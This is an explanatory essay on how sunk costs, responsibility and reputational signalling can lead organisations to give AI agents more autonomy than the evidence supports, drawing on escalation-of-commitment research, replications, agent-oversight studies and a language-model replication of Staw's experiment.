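# Sunk costs, signals of confidence and public demonstrations in decisions to give AI systems more autonomy

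## When is an AI system given too much autonomy, and when is that escalation of commitment?

A company runs an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, accounts or databases. The agent issues refunds and corrects customer records, and an employee approves each action before it takes effect. The company has spent $3 million on the agent and now has to decide whether to drop the approval step.

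Many organisations have to decide whether to give an AI system more autonomy, often after spending heavily on it, promising it in public or setting a date to demonstrate it. One way such decisions go wrong is escalation of commitment, which means continuing or enlarging a course of action after bad news about it because of what one has already committed rather than what it will yield. Research on it goes back to Barry Staw's 1976 experiment with business students. An organisation that escalates may let an AI system act with less human checking than the evidence supports. Organisations can also make that mistake because they misjudge the risks or are racing a rival, and sometimes removing a human check is correct.

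Autonomy here means the range of actions a system may take without a person approving, supervising or being able to stop each one. It differs from ability, since a simple agent that runs calculations all day with nobody watching has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something developers choose and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level, observer. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on one of these is not enough to decide whether people should stop checking an agent's work.

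A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The $3 million is a sunk cost if the company cannot resell the agent. A signal is an action that others read as evidence of something they cannot see, such as a manager's ability or a product's readiness. People believe a costly signal because faking it would be expensive. Dropping the approval step can work as a signal because customers and investors see that the company lets the agent work alone, but have no way to inspect its error rate.

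### What the approval step is worth

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a month. Reviewing an action costs $2, reviewers catch 80% of harmful errors, and a harmful error that gets through costs $5,000 on average. Reviewing every action then costs $20,000 a month, and whether that saves money depends on how often the agent makes harmful errors.

| Harmful error rate | Errors a month | Monthly cost without review | Monthly cost with review |
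|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $50,000 | $20,000 + $10,000 = $30,000 |
| 0.03% | 3 | $15,000 | $20,000 + $3,000 = $23,000 |

At 0.1%, dropping review would cost the company $20,000 a month. At 0.03% it would save $8,000. The break-even point is the rate at which the average saving from reviewing one action equals the $2 it costs:

rate × 0.8 × $5,000 = $2, so rate = 0.05%.

This sum leaves out the $3 million because it would have to be added to both columns, which would not change the difference between them. The answer would be the same if the company had spent $30 million or had received the agent as a gift. The sum also gives a usable definition of "too much autonomy". An agent has too much when its operator could have kept a check that would prevent more harm than it costs, counting harm to people outside the company.

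People find it hard to ignore past spending when deciding whether to continue a project. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that could build a plane invisible to radar, just as another firm began selling a faster and more economical one. Of the 48 students told that the $10 million project was 90% complete, 41 chose to finish it. Of the 60 told that the company had spent nothing and would be using its last $1 million of research funds, 10 chose to go ahead. The money still to be spent was about the same in both versions.

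Two assumptions in the refund example are doubtful. The first is that a harmful error costs $5,000 on average. Suppose one harmful error in a thousand costs $10 million, perhaps because the agent wipes every customer's records, while the rest still cost $5,000. The average rises to about $15,000, and the break-even error rate falls to about 0.017%. At an error rate of 0.03%, dropping review seemed to save money, but it would now lose the company about $16,000 a month. Its managers would probably not notice, because with three harmful errors a month, a $10 million error would happen only about once in 28 years. They could learn almost nothing about that risk from several years without review in which no such error happened. If a loss of that size would bankrupt the company, they have reason to pay more for review than the average loss alone would justify.

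The 80% catch rate is the other doubtful figure. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by the AI developer Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a test of something similar. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more requests. With a 13.6% catch rate, the break-even error rate in the refund example rises from 0.05% to about 0.29%.

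Anthropic published these results to explain why an automated check would replace approval of each action as the default, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in a mock environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, and a $2 review should involve more attention than a click. Still, a company whose reviewers perform like these testers is getting very little for its $20,000. Dropping the reviewers for that reason would not be escalation of commitment, but the company would need a better check to replace them.

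Managers can also choose to review only some actions, such as the irreversible ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI model classified nearly a million tool calls, which are single uses of a tool by an agent, and rated only 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that share, the company in the example could review its 80 irreversible actions a month for $160. If those 80 actions caused even half of the harm, reviewing them would save about $6,000 a month at the lower error rate of 0.03%. An agent that pays refunds would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions, but review could cost many times more and still save money.

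In the same study, experienced users of the coding agent let it run with no manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is still a form of supervision.

### When going on after bad news is right

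People do not have to abandon a system whenever they get bad news about it. In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Gwern collects the case for persistence and argues that much of what people call the sunk cost fallacy is a sensible way of learning, or carelessness.

Past work can make a project cheap to finish. The $3 million is gone, but the company may still have what it bought. If finishing the agent would cost another $200,000 and replacing it would cost $2 million, the company should compare those two figures. Northcraft and Wolf set out this reasoning in 1984, in a life-cycle model of projects. In the passages that Gwern quotes, they argue that whether to continue after a financial setback depends on the stage of the project and the size of the setback. They add that the expected return on further spending was rising in some experiments that psychologists had interpreted as showing irrational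 persistence.

Arkes and Blumer accepted that continuing can make sense for someone waiting for a bus, since each further minute makes the bus more likely to come, but they denied that this explained most of their own results. Their radar plane example is weaker evidence for them than it first appears, because the plane was 90% complete, and in several later experiments that Gwern cites, closeness to completion influenced people's choices more than the amount spent.

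Past spending can also be evidence. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to take account of sunk costs because of the information they provide, because of reputation, or because money and time are limited. The argument from information depends on the hazard, which here means the chance that the next dollar finishes the job, given that the earlier dollars did not. If the hazard rises with spending, a large past investment is a good sign, but if it falls, the same investment is a warning, because the problem remains unsolved after that much spending. The amount already spent provides no information only if the hazard is constant. So a company whose error rate has halved with each round of work has grounds to pay for another round. A company that has spent the same sum but whose error rate has stayed at 0.1% for a year has much weaker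 grounds.

*Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) treats past spending as a substitute for memory. A person who has forgotten why a project began may reasonably infer from its cost that the reasons were good. In the paper's experiment, subjects normally became less eager to finish a project as its sunk cost rose, but this pattern reversed when the experimenters limited what subjects could remember. An organisation with minutes and test reports has less excuse for inferring the reasons from the cost, since it can look them up.

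The information from a trial can justify its cost. Suppose the engineers have repaired the agent, but nobody knows whether its error rate is still 0.1% or has dropped to 0.03%. Keeping review for one more month wastes at most $8,000, while dropping it too early loses $20,000 every month until someone notices. In that extra month, reviewers would catch about eight harmful errors if the repair had failed and two or three if it had worked, which is usually enough to show which is true.

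Some failures are temporary. If half of last month's errors came from a faulty price list that a clerk has since corrected, last month's error rate is a poor forecast of next month's. Managers may need several rounds of failure before they can tell a passing cause from a lasting one. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues describe a similar account by the researcher McCain in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, in which people keep investing until they learn why a project fails, and then stop.

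These arguments support continuing the project much more strongly than they support removing the human check. The company can keep every approval in place while it finishes the agent or waits to see whether a repair has worked, and it can even reduce the agent's autonomy during that time. The errors that reviewers catch are also its best source of information about the error rate.

### A four-part test

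An organisation that gives an AI system too much autonomy has escalated its commitment only if all of these are true:

1. It had already committed money, effort or its public word to the system.
2. The people deciding knew of bad news about the system.
3. They could have narrowed its autonomy.
4. They kept or widened that autonomy for the sake of what they had already committed, or to avoid the look of a retreat.

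A start-up that has not yet spent or promised anything may give its first agent far too much authority, but it has no earlier commitment to escalate. A firm that removes human approval purely to impress investors is not escalating a commitment either. It is sending a signal, perhaps a reckless one, that it would have sent even if it had no past decisions to defend.

It can be hard to establish whether a decision maker knew that a project was failing. Radzicki and colleagues report an objection by Bowen, a co-author, that information can show a project is failing only if the decision maker has a credible standard, set beforehand, to compare it with. Their example is Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, whose projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion and whose expected operating loss passed $300 million. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross treated it as a textbook case of escalation.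 But the provincial premier, William Bennett, told Radzicki and colleagues that the fair's purposes had included tourism, trade and lasting improvements to the site, so an operating loss did not show that it had failed by those standards.

Bennett had staked his political career on the fair, so his account deserves some caution. Bowen's demand for a standard is still reasonable, and managers can often meet it for AI systems. If the refund company writes down a limit of 0.05% before the trial and then measures 0.1%, nobody can later describe the bad news as a matter of opinion.

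Managers can narrow an agent's autonomy by again requiring approval for every action, by limiting it to actions they can undo, or by removing its access to payments. Feng and colleagues would class the loss of a tool as a cut in "agency", the capacity to act, and use "autonomy" for the user's involvement, but reducing either one limits what the system can do unsupervised. Leaving the agent's autonomy unchanged counts as a decision only for people who could have narrowed it. A support team with no authority over the settings has not made that decision, though someone above it may have.

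Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* gives a workable definition of the motive. People honour sunk costs if they choose one option but would have chosen the other had they sunk nothing, with everything else the same. Because everything else must be the same, the managers should be compared with someone who receives the agent today in its present state, with the same contracts, test results and cost of finishing it, but who has paid nothing for it and promised nobody anything. If that person would keep the approval step, managers who drop it are honouring sunk costs.

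Doody goes on to defend the practice. People depend on others' willingness to work with them, so they have reason to want a flattering account of their past, and carrying on can hide a mistake that stopping would expose. That may well make persistence reasonable for the manager, but it does not make the agent any safer, and the customers whose records the agent corrupts do not benefit from the manager's reputation. A decision made to save face therefore meets the fourth condition even when it was shrewd.

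### Why the motive is hardest to prove

Budgets, test reports and system settings can establish the first three conditions. Establishing the motive requires a comparison with what the same people would have decided if they had not already spent so much, and that decision never took place. People who spend a lot on something also tend to have believed in it more from the start than people who do not. If they later stick with it, the old belief explains their behaviour just as well as the spending does.

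Guenzel's *In Too Deep* avoids this problem by studying company mergers in which the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between signing and completion, the buyer pays more for the same business, for reasons unrelated to its quality or to anyone's faith in it. When this chance increase in cost was fairly large rather than fairly small, buyers later sold the businesses at an 8–9% lower rate. The effect was 30–50% smaller once the chief executive who had made the purchase was gone. Market movements that left the price unchanged had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that sunk costs influence experienced executives when large sums are at stake, though the effect was fairly modest.

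Decisions about AI autonomy rarely come with an accident of that kind, so two rival explanations are hard to rule out. One is overoptimism. A manager who sincerely believes the error rate is 0.03% when it is 0.1% will drop review because of a wrong number, and would do the same if the agent had cost nothing. Better measurement would correct that mistake. But spending can itself make people more optimistic, which makes overoptimism hard to separate from escalation. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the radar plane's chance of financial success, those who had read that most of the money was already spent gave it 41 out of 100 on average, and the others gave it 34. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or came from the decision to continue. Optimism counts as escalation only if it would have been weaker without the earlier commitment.

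The other explanation is competition. A company may drop the approval step because customers are leaving for a rival whose agent works faster. That decision is based on future revenue, and the company would face the same pressure if it had built its agent last week for almost nothing. The result can still be too much autonomy, especially where customers bear the losses. Gwern suspects that the convincing examples of sunk cost behaviour in organisations mostly have causes like this one and have little to do with psychology. Guenzel's evidence on mergers counts against the strongest version of that view, because competition does not explain why a firm would keep an acquisition longer after a chance rise in the price it paid.

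For any particular AI system, the evidence about motive will usually be circumstantial. Managers may have written that they could not stop after spending so much, or after announcing a date. They may have loosened a safety threshold after the system missed it. A successor with the same test results may have restored the human check within weeks. Even this last sign is ambiguous. As Guenzel points out about earlier research on chief executives, a new leader may have different information, or a board that wanted a change of strategy anyway. Without any such evidence, an observer who has established the first three conditions can conclude that the organisation allowed too much autonomy after bad news, but cannot say why.

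## Do people commit more to a failing course because they chose it?

Motives are easier to test in an experiment than in a real organisation, because experimenters can control who makes the first choice and what news follows it. Barry Staw controlled both in his 1976 experiment.

### Staw's experiment

Staw gave 240 business students a written case about a company with falling profits. The company was about to put an extra $10 million into research and development at one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that another financial officer had already chosen it. Some students then read that, five years later, the funded division had returned to profit while the other had kept declining. The rest read the reverse. Every student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured commitment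 by how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

Students gave more to the division if they had chosen it than if they had inherited it, and more if it had failed than if it had recovered. They gave the most when they had chosen it and it had failed. The F values, which compare the differences between groups with the spread within each group, were 14.40 for responsibility, 17.93 for the division's results and 5.56 for the extra effect of the two together. In an experiment of this size, chance alone would produce an F value above 3.9 about one time in twenty.

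Staw explained the pattern by self-justification, the wish to show oneself or others that an earlier decision was right. A student who picked a division and watched it lose money can admit the mistake by moving the money elsewhere, or put in more and hope to be proved right. Students who inherited the choice, or whose choice did well, have no mistake of their own to justify. If Staw is right, responsibility should matter mainly after bad news. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another.

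Without the interaction, the result could be explained more simply by the students' initial preferences. A student who picked consumer products presumably thought it the better division, whereas one who inherited it may have preferred the other. Students who chose their division would then give it more money, whether the news was good or bad, because they already preferred it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed a similar explanation in *Preference-based escalation* (2009).

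The amount already spent was $10 million in every version of Staw's case, so his experiment tests the effect of having made a choice. It cannot show whether a larger sunk cost would have made people commit more.

### Later attempts to repeat the result

Two teams have since run Staw's case with larger samples. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues gave it to 400 online workers (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025). Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave a Polish translation to 365 people, most of them aged 26 or under (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021).

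In both replications, people gave more money to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly. Staw found the opposite, so Białek and colleagues are wrong to describe their result as consistent with his. The gap in funding was substantial in the larger replication, at 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

On responsibility the two replications disagree. Białek and colleagues found no effect at all, with an F value of 0.05. Dhanda and colleagues found one of 0.41 standard deviations, not far below the 0.49 they calculated for the original. Their averages, out of the $20 million available, were:

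| News about the funded division | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million | $2.47 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million | $1.42 million |

The self-justification account predicts a larger difference in the bottom row than in the top row. The difference was smaller in the bottom row, but the interaction was not reliable (F = 1.20). Białek and colleagues found no interaction either (F = 0.15).

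The bottom row is also the relevant one for escalation, because it compares people who had received the same bad news. Those who had made the choice gave the failing division $1.42 million more than those who had not, a difference of a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Dhanda and colleagues do not list this among the differences their follow-up tests supported. Even the people who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the new money, so on average they were moving away from it.

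Small samples do not easily explain the missing interaction. If it were as large as Staw reported, an experiment with 400 people would detect it about 87% of the time and one the size of the Polish study about 83% of the time, so both would miss it only about 2% of the time. But early published studies often overestimate effects, and both experiments could have missed a weaker interaction.

The Polish team also left out a step from Staw's procedure. Staw had asked students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, but Białek and colleagues thought this would affect how well people remembered the material. If people commit themselves partly by defending a choice in writing, the omission could have removed the effect of responsibility. Carelessness is a less likely reason for the null result, because only 11% of participants took the easy option of splitting the money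 evenly, and excluding them barely changed the results.

Older attempts were no more consistent. Białek and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment that found escalation in simulated management decisions, a 1993 experiment that did not find it in marketing, and a 2017 comparison in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. FORRT, a group that promotes open research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry lists the Polish study as a failure and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. Its *Deescalation strategies* entry records one failed attempt to repeat a well-known comparison of ways to reduce escalation.

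The effect of responsibility also failed to replicate in a different task. A 2007 paper by Wong and Kwong asked people to imagine waiting for a bus with two friends, with a $10 bet on whether it would come soon. Some imagined having made the bet themselves, and others imagined taking it over from a friend. The paper reported that people were more willing to continue a bet of their own, by 0.81 standard deviations, and also more willing to continue when they expected to find out what would have happened had they done so. Dhanda and colleagues gave the scenario to 568 people and reproduced neither result. They also repeated an older experiment on whether people choose gambles so as to avoid regret, and 79% of their participants took the safer gamble whatever they expected to learn afterwards. Fear of regret is therefore not a well-supported alternative to self-justification as an explanation.

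The best recent support for Staw's idea comes from Martens and Orzen's *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021). They rebuilt his experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics, which normally include paying people according to their decisions. They varied whether people were responsible for the first investment, whether the news was good or bad, and whether it came with a gain or a loss. People reacted differently to bad news when it was tied to a financial loss and when the first investment had been their own. If people commit more to justify an earlier choice, their reactions should depend on factors like these. People may defend a choice only after it has led to a loss, which would make the effect real but narrower than Staw supposed.

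If Staw was right about the interaction, a bad safety test result can make the people who chose a system more committed to it, so testing could backfire. The two replications suggest instead that people may favour a system they chose but still cut its funding when it does badly, and that a clear enough failure should persuade them. On that evidence, the managers of the refund agent would probably respond to a measured error rate of 0.1% only somewhat less strongly than an outsider would.

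### The separate effect of money already spent

Experiments on sunk costs vary how much people spent, or whether they spent anything. In the best known, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a theatre season ticket at Ohio University $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. They all held the same tickets, so the price they had paid should have made no difference.

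Arkes and Blumer's season-ticket study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. After they left out six people who had bought tickets as couples, each group had fewer than 20 members, and the result was barely statistically significant on a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction. The effect did not last into the second half of the season. If a larger sunk cost has a stronger effect, people who had paid $13 should also have come more often than people who had paid $8, but the two groups came about as often as each other.

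Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, raise another objection, that buyers may have taken a higher price as a sign of better plays. Arkes and Blumer's study was partly protected against this, since the buyers had already asked for a season ticket and the seller described the discounts as a promotion. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues dealt with the problem more thoroughly in an experiment with 1,806 people. Participants bought entry to a paid counting task, knowing that the price would be $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 but not which, so they could learn nothing about the task from the price they drew. Paying $2 more made them continue for 1.1 minutes longer, when the average was about 14 minutes. This effect, 0.09 standard deviations, was on the border of statistical significance.

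The same team then varied how long YouTube users had to watch an advertisement before they could skip it, across 11,328 videos. Time spent on an advertisement is also a sunk cost, but longer waits did not make people watch more of the video overall, and they made more people leave before it began. Earlier field experiments with water purifiers, mosquito nets and extra tutorials also found that paying more did not lead people to use a product more. Those experiments all relied on discounts, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that people may treat a discount as a gain and so have no loss to recover.

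Studies of imagined decisions give much firmer results. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated experiments published by the researcher Soman in 2001, with 821 participants. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the methods before data collection, which prevents researchers from adjusting them to suit the results. When people chose between two projects, money already spent on one made them more likely to choose it, with an association of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 in the original. Time already spent had an association of 0.32, although Soman had found almost none. The effect of time matters for AI projects because much of the investment is engineers' work. However, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) describe sunk cost effects as well documented for economic decisions but mixed for costs such as mental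 effort.

The same people can treat sunk costs differently in imagined and real decisions. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, asked participants whether to continue a project with a second investment, and did not find the usual bias. According to Białek and colleagues, these participants honoured sunk costs in traditional hypothetical scenarios but did the opposite when they actually had to invest. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* similarly reports plenty of survey evidence but limited, inconsistent evidence from behaviour.

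A manager deciding about an AI agent is making a real decision, but mostly with the company's money. Guenzel's evidence from mergers is closer to that situation than evidence from theatre tickets, and it does show that sunk costs affect executives.

### Why past spending might hold people

Sunk costs could influence even people who are not responsible for them. Arkes and Blumer drew one explanation from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further loss of the same size hurts less than the one before. Suppose losing x million dollars causes √x units of pain. If a company has lost nothing, losing $1 million causes its managers 1 unit of pain. If it has already lost $10 million, losing another million adds only √11 − √10, or about 0.15 units. Managers of the second company will take risks that managers of the first would refuse,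 because further losses would hurt them little while a recovery would be a great relief. Stopping also turns a possible loss into a certain one, which people particularly dislike.

This explanation applies to anyone who counts the old loss as part of the present decision, including a new manager who inherits it. Arkes and Blumer found some support for it when they rewrote their radar plane story in the third person. The share of participants who chose to fund the plane fell from 85% to 64% when the story was about a firm called Acme Airlines instead of their own company, and to 5% when Acme had spent nothing. Removing the past spending lowered the share more than removing the personal role did, though it also meant the plane was no longer nearly finished.

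They tried the same comparison with a choice between two ski trips and found no effect of personal involvement. In the original version, people had mistakenly bought a $100 ticket and a $50 ticket for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip anyway. When the trips were prizes that had cost them nothing, 44 of 86 still chose it. This also weakens the example as evidence of sunk costs, since people who had spent nothing chose almost the same way. The original result was not very stable either. When Arkes and Blumer gave the original question to another 181 students, only about a third chose the expensive trip.

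Arkes and Blumer argued that people show the sunk cost effect because they do not want to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000, either on delivery trucks or on a new printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a press that was 50% faster than the one they had, for $10,000. Of the students whose company had bought trucks, 77% accepted, compared with 53% of those whose company had just bought a press. For the second group, buying another press would have made the first look like a waste of money. A company that has recently paid for an AI agent could turn down a better one, or a better automatic check on its work, for the same reason.

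### Which influences have the most support

The broadest review of this research is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis in which Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues pooled results from many experiments. Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, report that it covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more after spending money and time. It also found support for several influences within the decision maker:

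- responsibility for the first decision
- expertise and confidence
- expected regret about stopping
- threats to the person's ego or reputation, which were among the strongest predictors

Sleesman and colleagues concluded that self-justification was central to explaining escalation, but later large replications of Staw's case and the bus bet have weakened that conclusion. Averaging many studies, as they did, reduces random error but cannot correct for experiments left unpublished because they found no effect. The finding on reputation does not depend on Staw's interaction, though, and it fits organisations well because managers often have to defend an AI project to people who can end their careers.

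How close a project is to completion is a strong alternative to the amount spent as an explanation for why people continue with it. An AI system that its developers describe as almost ready may therefore be harder to delay than one that has only been expensive. But "almost ready" is a forecast, and a failed test should cast doubt on it.

Most experiments stop after one decision, whereas companies usually review a troubled project many times. Jackson and colleagues gave 110 students a version of the radar plane story with up to five funding decisions and more bad news before each new one. At the first chance to abandon the project, an estimated 98% chose to continue. By the fourth chance, the estimate had fallen to 68%. Those who continued also put in less money and became angrier and less confident.

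Repeated bad news therefore does reduce people's commitment, though slowly. The experiment does not show how much of the delay was due to sunk costs, because it had no group that started without them. Its participants also had no money at stake. Jackson and colleagues mention an earlier study in which funding fell at the second decision after bad news and then rose at the third, so the decline may not always be steady.

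### The same task given to a language model

Companies increasingly ask AI models where to invest, and some let the models act on their own advice. An AI model might help a company notice that it is letting sunk costs influence its decisions, or it might have learned the same habit from human writing. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested this by giving versions of Staw's case to o4-mini, an OpenAI language model, in 6,500 trials.

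When the model decided alone, it moved money away from failure much more sharply than people do. When it had made the first choice itself and received bad news, it gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, and never more than $8 million in 500 trials. After good news, it gave $14.41 million. When someone else had made the first choice and it had gone badly, the model gave the failing division slightly more, $5.18 million. Responsibility had the opposite effect to the one Staw reported. This may be partly because the model in the responsible role was told in its instructions that its continued employment depended on sound judgement.

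In 500 trials as an adviser, the model never supported a vice president who wanted to reinvest in a failing division. But it supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials, and after good results it usually supported moving money away from the successful division. These answers are hard to reconcile with sound financial reasoning, and they cast some doubt on how well the experiment measured support.

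Two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. When one copy made the decision and the other only advised, 46.2% of the discussions ended in escalation. When the two were equals who had to decide together, 99.2% did. If that is right, adding a second AI model as a check could make a decision worse. But the reported figures contain an error. Barkett and colleagues give the average share of money for consumer products as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, the same numbers as the escalation rates, and as 0.487 overall. The groups were almost equal in size, so those averages would give an overall average of about 0.73. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

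In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, his job and reputation were at risk, he was going through a divorce, and he had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget, or about $34 million. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison group without these pressures, so they cannot tell which of them mattered. The model may also have been accurately portraying how such a man would act. Funding the division might even have served his interests, since his stock options depended on it.

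The results come from a single model dated April 2025, which much more capable models have since replaced. These results are better evidence of how instructions can change a model's decisions than of how today's models behave. A company that wants an AI model's opinion on whether to continue a project should probably not ask it to speak as the project's champion.

An AI agent can also be right to persist with a damaged plan. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) works out mathematically when it should. Changing a plan causes disruption if other people or systems have arranged their own work around it. Suppose an agent can repair a travel plan by changing 2 bookings or write a better plan that changes 15, and each change causes the travellers $10 worth of disruption. The new plan then causes $130 more disruption. If both plans take equal effort to prepare, the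 agent should choose the new one only if it is otherwise better by more than $130.

In Tewari's model, an agent may be right to continue with a plan that it would never choose if it were starting fresh. This does not count as escalation if the test is what a newcomer would do, because a newcomer who took over the plan today would face the same $130 of disruption and would also keep it. The model is a theory of what agents should do, and Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, did not test it on any AI system's decisions about sunk costs.

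### From budgets to safety decisions

Staw's students risked only an imaginary company's money. Letting an AI system act with less human checking can hurt people outside the company, and this risk might make managers either more careful or more anxious to prove they were right.

*Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with 1,592 people, who were more willing to continue a futile and immoral act, and found it more acceptable, if they had already invested in it. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) found that past investment had less influence when continuing would harm other people. The two findings are compatible, since harm can weaken the effect without removing it. But both come from short experiments in which the scenario states the harm, so participants don't have to estimate it. The managers of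 the refund agent would see an error rate and would have to work out what it meant for customers.

People can also make very poor safety decisions for reasons other than sunk costs. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* describes an older role-play in which groups acted as the managers of a company selling a dangerous drug. None of the 57 groups that received the standard version would withdraw the drug, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. In Armstrong's questionnaire about that decision, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible. He attributed the gap to the role, since people who act as managers may feel responsible to the owners and forget everyone else. The role-play does not separate the effect of money already spent on the drug from that of future profits. But it shows that groups can keep a dangerous product on the market when their members think their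 job is to protect the business, and managers who oversee a company's AI systems may see their job the same way.

If the effect that Dhanda and colleagues found carried over to decisions about AI autonomy at the same size, it would matter mostly in close cases. Their participants gave a failing division $1.42 million more out of $20 million, or about 7% of the budget, when they had chosen it themselves. A preference that strong might lead managers to drop the approval step when the agent's error rate was 0.06%, just above the break-even rate of 0.05%, but would be much less likely to do so at 0.5%. Real managers have more to lose than the online workers in the study, which could strengthen the effect, but they also have test reports to consult and colleagues and auditors to correct them.

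In the budget tasks, Staw's participants could show commitment only by giving a division more money. A company with an AI agent can also choose whether to keep a person checking every action, and it can go on paying for the agent without removing that check. Managers who want to prove that they chose well might spend more on repairs, which would protect customers, or they might remove the check to show that the agent no longer needs it. An experiment that offered both options would test escalation in autonomy much more directly than a budget task does.

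## Why can pressing ahead make a leader look better?

A manager who is not biased towards past choices can still have good personal reasons to continue a failing project. Boards, investors and future employers reward managers who seem able, but they cannot measure ability directly, so they infer it from what managers do. Economists have built models in which managers judge the risks correctly and still persist too long or launch too early, because of what those actions lead others to believe.

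### Hiding a poor first choice

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut published an early model of this kind in 1989. A manager picks a project and later learns privately that another would have been better. Switching would raise the company's profits but reveal that the first choice was poor. Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, cites their paper for the idea that managers may rationally escalate their commitment to protect a reputation for competence.

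Suppose that half of all managers are able, and that able managers choose the right supplier for an AI system 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. If every manager who chose wrongly switched supplier, 10% of the able managers and 40% of the others would switch. An employer who saw a manager switch would estimate a 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20%, chance that the manager was able. For a manager who stayed with the first supplier, the chance would be 90 ÷ (90 + 60), or 60%. Switching would therefore lower the employer's estimate by 40 percentage points compared with staying. A manager who knew the supplier was poor, but bore little of the cost, would do better to stay with it.

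If every manager who chose wrongly stays with their supplier, employers learn nothing from seeing a manager stay, and their estimate returns to 50%. The managers gain nothing as a group, and their companies keep poor suppliers. But any one of them who switched would still appear to have chosen badly.

This argument works only if the employer cannot see the bad news. An employer who reads the same test reports as the manager already knows the choice was poor, so continuing hides nothing. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, report experiments in which hidden information played a key role in when people escalated. They see this as useful, because organisations can change who knows what. On this account, an AI agent's error rate is most likely to lead to escalation when only the team that chose the agent knows it.

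The failed replications of Staw's experiment are not strong evidence against this explanation. The experiment did not test it, because his participants had no employer to hide the results from.

### Bold at first and stubborn later

The wish to look able can push managers in different directions at different times. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who wants to appear to be a fast learner. Fast learners have good information early, so they have reason to act on it strongly. To look like one, the manager at first changes the company's investments by more than the information justifies. Later the manager changes course too little when new information arrives, because a large change would suggest that the earlier information was poor.

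A new head of AI might behave this way by removing human checks after a few good weeks and then refusing to restore them when errors rise. Psychologists might say this person was adjusting their beliefs to fit past actions, and Prendergast and Stole relate their results to that research. In their model, though, the manager's beliefs are accurate. The theory can fit both boldness and stubbornness, so it is hard to test without knowing when a manager should switch from one to the other.

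Evidence from real careers is mixed. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers of share funds in the early 1990s. Younger managers held more conventional portfolios than older ones and took less risk specific to their own fund, the opposite of what we would expect if having more to prove made them bolder. They had reason to be careful, because they were more likely than older managers to lose their jobs if their results were poor or their investments differed a lot from those of similar funds.

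In *Career concerns and the busy life of the young CEO*, Li, Low and Makhija (2017) found that younger chief executives were more likely than older ones to enter new lines of business and to leave existing ones, apparently without making their firms less efficient. In an earlier version (2011), they interpreted this as consistent with an attempt to signal confidence.

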